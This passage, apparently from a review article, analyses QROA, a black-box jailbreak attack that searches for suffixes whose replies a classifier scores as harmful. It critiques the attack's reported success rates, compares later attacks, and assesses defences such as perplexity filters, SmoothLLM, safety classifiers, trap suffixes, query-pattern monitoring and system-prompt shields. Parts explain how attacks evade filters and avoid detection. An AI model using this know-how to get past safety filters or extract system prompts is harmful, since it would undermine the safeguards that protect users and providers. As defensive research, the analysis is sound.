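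At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a suffix tends to work always or never, and the choice of threshold hardly matters. The 84% measured at that setting is therefore close to a single-query success rate, unlike the 92% in the main results. These two figures and the 57% in the cost comparison are all for QROA on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but each was measured under different conditions.

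### The judge and the arithmetic

The RoBERTa classifier that guides QROA's search also does most of the scoring for the reported success rate, so harmless replies that it misclassifies as harmful can raise that rate.

Human readers do find replies of this kind. Sitawarin and colleagues describe a model that was asked for instructions for an explosive and gave a food recipe, saying the ingredients were for a bomb. They counted this as a failed attack, but a classifier that has learned to recognize a compliant tone could easily count it as a success.

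The choice of judge can greatly change the reported success rate. Liu and colleagues scored every attack twice, once with GPT-4 as the judge and once with a list of refusal phrases. ArtPrompt, an attack that hides words in pictures made of text characters, had a success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo of 14.1% with GPT-4 as the judge and 93.8% with the list. Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-4's agreement with human experts was about 90% and the list's was about 50%.

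Jawad and colleagues guard against false positives from their classifier with manual checks and with GPT-4o as a second judge. GPT-4o is the better safeguard against this error because it took no part in the search, so the search couldn't exploit its mistakes. A result is more credible when GPT-4o's verdict matches the classifier's, though the two could still share a weakness, such as labeling a confident but useless answer as harmful. The rates would be easier to trust if a judge independent of the search had produced all of them.

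Some of the percentages can't be right for the stated sample sizes. In a sample of 50 requests, every rate must be a multiple of 2%, but the third version reports 25%, 57% and 69%. In a sample of 20, every rate must be a multiple of 5%, but it reports 44% and 96%. Averaging over several runs or dropping requests from the count could produce such numbers.

The first version has a plainer inconsistency. For Vicuna at 20,000 queries, Jawad and Brunel report that 40% of requests meet the 40% threshold and 50% meet the 50% threshold. Any suffix that works half the time also works 40% of the time, so the second figure can't exceed the first if both describe the same requests. Two other entries in the table are impossible with the 50 requests that the paper describes: 40.62% equals 13 out of 32, and 73.3% fits 22 out of 30. The table seems to combine runs of different sizes, so the two Vicuna figures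 probably describe different sets of requests.

Success rates of 84% or 92% are far too high to come from rounding or a few missing requests, so these problems don't suggest that QROA fails. But they are a reason to ignore differences of five or ten points, including most of those between QROA and its closest rivals.

### Query-only attacks since QROA

The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers have since attacked newer ones with far fewer queries. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, from October 2025, cites QROA but doesn't rerun it. Its attack, which asks the target model to compare candidate prompts, had a budget of 200 queries for each of 50 AdvBench requests:

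| Target model | Success before the search | Success after the search | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

The attack started from templates that other researchers had written by hand for particular models, and the templates alone succeeded on more than half the requests to GPT-4 Turbo. QROA's basic search used no such templates. Starting from a random suffix did not change the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 100% to 78% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The attack on Claude then took 27.9 queries on average, still a small fraction of QROA's budget. However, its success criterion was easier to meet than ASR@20%, because a judge model only had to rate a reply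 harmful, and there was no minimum success rate over 30 trials.

Unlike QROA, the attack works only if the target model compares jailbreak prompts when asked. GPT-4o mini consistently refused, so the search had no comparisons to guide it. QROA reached a 44% success rate on that model because it can learn from any reply that its classifier can score.

Two attacks from 2026 share QROA's central idea of searching for prompts whose replies a judge scores as harmful. In June, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, introduced Indirect Harm Optimization, which trains a language model to write the attacks. They report considerably higher success than the best earlier methods. The trained model also works on requests and target models that weren't used in its training, so one training run can serve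 many attacks, whereas QROA's basic search has to be repeated for each one.

In October, *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested another such attack, which also uses only the model's replies, on AdvBench requests and five open-weight models, and reported a success rate of up to 89.23% by HarmBench's measure. The paper describes scoring replies for harm as a departure from existing optimization attacks, which it says all maximize a token-level proxy for compliance. QROA is a counterexample, because Jawad and Brunel had been scoring whole replies for harm since June 2024.

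## Defences tested and untested

Jawad and colleagues measured almost all of QROA's success rates on models with no added defence. The only defence they tested was a perplexity filter, which targets the gibberish that suffix searches tend to produce.

### Perplexity filters

A language model gives each token in a text a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns the probabilities of $n$ tokens into one number:

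$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the product is 0.004 and the perplexity is $250^{1/4}$, or about 4. Ordinary text has low perplexity because grammar and subject matter limit what can come next. A random-looking suffix follows neither, so each of its tokens might have a probability of one in 100,000, for a perplexity of 100,000. This is higher than the 32,000 that would result from giving each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens an equal probability, because the model puts most of its probability on a few likely continuations and leaves the rest with less than an equal share.

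A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide the high perplexity of a short suffix. If a 15-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 10-token suffix has one of 100,000, the combined figure is only about 600. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches separately.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on GCG. They set each threshold at the highest value for any plain AdvBench request, so only text added by the attack could trigger the filter. GCG succeeded on 79% of requests to Vicuna-7B, but none of its prompts passed the filter. Jawad and Brunel describe this as a fall from 79% to 0%, which combines two separate measurements but is fair because a blocked prompt can't succeed.

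The filter also blocked harmless prompts. The windowed version flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions on average across five models, and 15% when Vicuna supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues considered dropping that many legitimate queries untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

### QROA with a fluency term

GCG's suffixes fail perplexity filters because its objective doesn't reward readable text. QROA-PPL, a variant of QROA, adds a term to each suffix's score that rises with the probability GPT-2 gives the suffix. The search can use this term because it needs only a total score for each suffix, not a gradient.

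Jawad and Brunel write that the change is possible because QROA doesn't use gradients. But Jain and colleagues had already added a perplexity term to GCG, which does use them. GCG couldn't find suffixes that were both fluent and effective. As Jain and colleagues gave fluency more weight, the attack's success rate fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix.

In the third version of the QROA paper, QROA-PPL succeeded on 58% of 40 AdvBench requests under the filter, compared with 78% without a defence, a difference of eight requests. The second version reports 52% and 73%, and the first doesn't include this test. If the third version's two rates came from independent samples, the 20-point drop would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the filter's true effect could be negligible or very large.

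The paper doesn't name the target model, though 78% is also QROA's result for Vicuna with 25,000 queries. It doesn't report how the unmodified attack did under the filter, so how much the fluency term helped is unknown. The unmodified attack would probably have done very badly. If the filter had been in place during the search, it would have blocked nearly every random starting suffix, leaving the surrogate model little but zeros to learn from.

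The paper also omits the filter's threshold and false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the 58% was achieved against a strict filter or one too loose to be a useful defence.

### When every attack must stay fluent

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested five attacks against one filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and found that the threshold can greatly change the result. Their filter estimates probabilities without a neural network, by counting how often pairs of adjacent tokens occur in a trillion tokens of text, and it checks every eight-token stretch of a prompt. They set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

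The filter stopped almost all the prompts from ordinary GCG and from PRS, an attack that improves a suffix by random search. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks to the filter and ran them on 300 HarmBench requests. The averages for ten open models were:

| Attack | No filter | Adapted, under the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
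| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG, which produce gibberish by default, still did better than the attacks designed to produce readable text. This makes QROA-PPL's result more plausible, especially because PRS also works without gradients. But PRS uses token probabilities and places the request inside a handwritten template, and QROA has neither advantage. QROA-PPL lost about a quarter of its successes, a larger share than any of these five attacks lost, though under a different filter.

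On 50 requests to Llama 2, the adapted PRS succeeded 62% of the time at the filter's original threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter to pass only 95% of natural text, PRS reached only about 25%. A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate users, and it affects some languages more than others. Even at the looser threshold, the filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

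### Random changes to the prompt

None of the studies of other defences below tested QROA, so the evidence comes from other attacks. GCG is usually the closest comparison because it also leaves the request intact and adds an optimized string.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in each copy and combines the model's replies by majority vote. If a suffix has a 10% chance of working in any one copy after these changes, the chance that it works in more than half of ten copies is about 1 in 7,000.

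Small changes to the text do seem to disable optimized suffixes. In the preprint *SmoothLLM* (2023), inserting extra characters equal to 10% of a GCG suffix's length cut its success rate to below 1%. QROA's suffixes may be just as fragile. Its final check sends each suffix 30 times unchanged, so it tests whether the suffix withstands the model's random sampling, but not whether it withstands changes to the text.

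If a provider used SmoothLLM, a QROA attacker would search against the defended model from the start and might find different suffixes from those that work on an undefended one. The closest evidence comes from Robey and colleagues, who found that SmoothLLM resisted versions of GCG adapted to defeat it.

Robey and colleagues describe the loss in normal performance as small but not negligible. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) takes a less favourable view, because character changes can make an ordinary request unintelligible to the model. Running several copies also takes time. In *TrapSuffix* (2026), Du, Fang and colleagues measured an average delay of 39 seconds.

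### Input and output classifiers

A provider can also run a classifier on the prompt before it reaches the model, or on the reply before it reaches the user. QROA looks vulnerable to both. It leaves the harmful request in plain words, which an input classifier can read. Its reward model favours replies that a classifier recognizes as harmful, and an output classifier should catch those replies, though the two classifiers could disagree about some of them.

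*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks against eight defences. GCG's average success rate was 57% with no added defence. It fell to 9% with a perplexity filter, 12% with Prompt Guard (a small classifier that detects jailbreak prompts) and 17% with Llama Guard 3 (a language model trained to recognize unsafe content). An older moderation classifier made no difference. With all eight defences together, the rate was 2%.

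PAIR and TAP, which write readable prompts, still succeeded 16% and 19% of the time against all eight. The attacks may not account for all of those successes, because models answered 42% of the study's questions with no attack, including most of those on subjects such as political campaigning. Basic QROA would probably perform more like GCG, but QROA-PPL's more fluent suffixes might be harder to detect.

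Newer classifiers do better. The comparison by Du and colleagues covers three open models and 100 harmful requests. The GCG figures here are averages over the three models:

| Defence | GCG success | Success across five attacks | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 5% | 36% | 0.1 s |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 23% | 38.8 s |
| Llama Guard, on replies | 15% | 25% | 0.4 s |
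| WildGuard, on prompts | 0% | 0% | 2.3 s |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 0% | 0% | 10.4 s |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner are language models trained to judge safety, and GuardReasoner reasons about a prompt before judging it. The attack success rates of zero against them are impressive, but the comparison does not include false-alarm rates, and a classifier could also reach zero by blocking far too many harmless prompts. Both classifiers are openly available, and the private ones that commercial providers now run may perform quite differently.

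### Trap suffixes

Du and colleagues propose TrapSuffix, a defence that fine-tunes the model so that a chosen set of rare token strings, the traps, score well in an attacker's search but don't produce harmful answers. The search should then either stall on a trap or succeed with a suffix that contains trap tokens, which the provider can recognize.

The abstract reports an average attack success rate "below 0.01%", but the results give 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 1%. That figure excludes attacks that produced a harmful answer with a traceable suffix. The model gave a harmful answer in 124 of 1,500 attempts, or about 8%, and the defence traced 109 of these. Tracing may help a provider identify an attacker, but only after the attacker has the answer.

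These results are also a weaker guide to QROA than the classifier results. Du and colleagues designed the traps for attacks that try to make a fixed target opening more probable. They train the model so that a trap appears to increase that probability, which QROA never measures. If a trap produces a harmless reply, an accurate reward model gives it a low score, so the search won't favour it. The fine-tuning might still make the model harder to jailbreak in general. When Du and colleagues barred GCG from using any of the traps, GCG still failed on all 25 requests they tried. It is not known whether a search guided by replies would also fail.

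### Detecting the search itself

All these defences judge one prompt at a time. But a basic QROA search, with its default budget of 25,000 queries, can send thousands of prompts that begin with the same harmful request and differ only in the last few tokens, and most of them get refusals. A provider could find this pattern by using simple text matching to compare a user's prompts. Legitimate software also sends thousands of prompts with the same opening, for example to sort customer reviews, but it seldom repeats a harmful request or gets thousands of refusals.

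Sending many queries also makes an attacker easier to detect, even with a filter too error-prone to block single prompts. Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity flags as part of a wider effort to identify malicious users. With their windowed filter, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary prompts would get about 90 flags, while a search through 1,000 random-looking suffixes would get close to 1,000. The provider would have to link the queries to one another and allow for differences between users, since a filter built on English text might flag most prompts written in Finnish.

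In August 2024, Jawad and Brunel ran QROA on GPT-3.5 Turbo for 50 requests, with an average of 3,600 queries per request, or about 180,000 in total. They completed the test, so whatever monitoring OpenAI had at the time evidently didn't stop them, but this is weak evidence about its monitoring now.

Once an attacker has a universal suffix, the kind that QROA-UNV looks for, the provider has less to detect because it sees one odd prompt for each new request instead of thousands of similar ones. The suffix still repeats across requests, and perhaps across users, so a provider that has identified it can block it by exact matching. Classifiers may also learn to recognize such strings, as they have with popular handwritten jailbreaks. In tests by Chu and colleagues, Prompt Guard cut the success rates of three well-known handwritten jailbreaks to zero, from a range of 43% to 62%.

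### Using the method for defence

Jawad and Brunel propose turning the surrogate model into a safety filter, whose predictions a provider could in principle use to block harmful suffixes. They haven't tested the idea, and the existing surrogate would need major changes. Its input is a suffix of fixed length, without the request, and it is trained on attacks on one request to one model. The training data includes no ordinary prompts, so the surrogate doesn't learn to let them through. The surrogate from a universal search would be a better starting point because it isn't tied to one request, but it would also need harmless examples.

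They have since applied black-box optimization to a different defensive problem. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, protect system prompts, which may contain confidential business rules, from users who try to make a model reveal them. Their method appends a short protective text, called a shield, to the system prompt. For a system prompt $P$ and shield $S$, the search solves

$$\min_S L(P \oplus S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(P \oplus S) \ge \tau,$$

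where $\oplus$ joins the two texts, $L$ measures how much of the system prompt leaks under 50 extraction attempts, $U$ measures how well the model still does its normal job, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable value of $U$.

As in QROA, the search adds text to a prompt, scores the replies and builds on the best results. But a language model writes the candidates, five at a time, after seeing the scores of earlier ones. This is closer to PAIR and TAP, which Jawad and Brunel had criticized for depending on an extra model. Using a language model makes sense here because a shield has to be an instruction that the protected model can follow.

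Jawad and Brunel tested the shields on extraction prompts that the search hadn't used. With one set of these prompts, GPT-4.1 mini revealed the substance of its system prompt in 59% of attempts without a defence, 51% with a plain instruction not to reveal it and 5% with a shield. For GPT-5 mini, the shield cut the rate from 42% to 8%. The extraction prompts came from existing collections, so the test doesn't show how well a shield would work against an attacker who optimized new prompts against it. They leave the use of shields against jailbreaks to future work.
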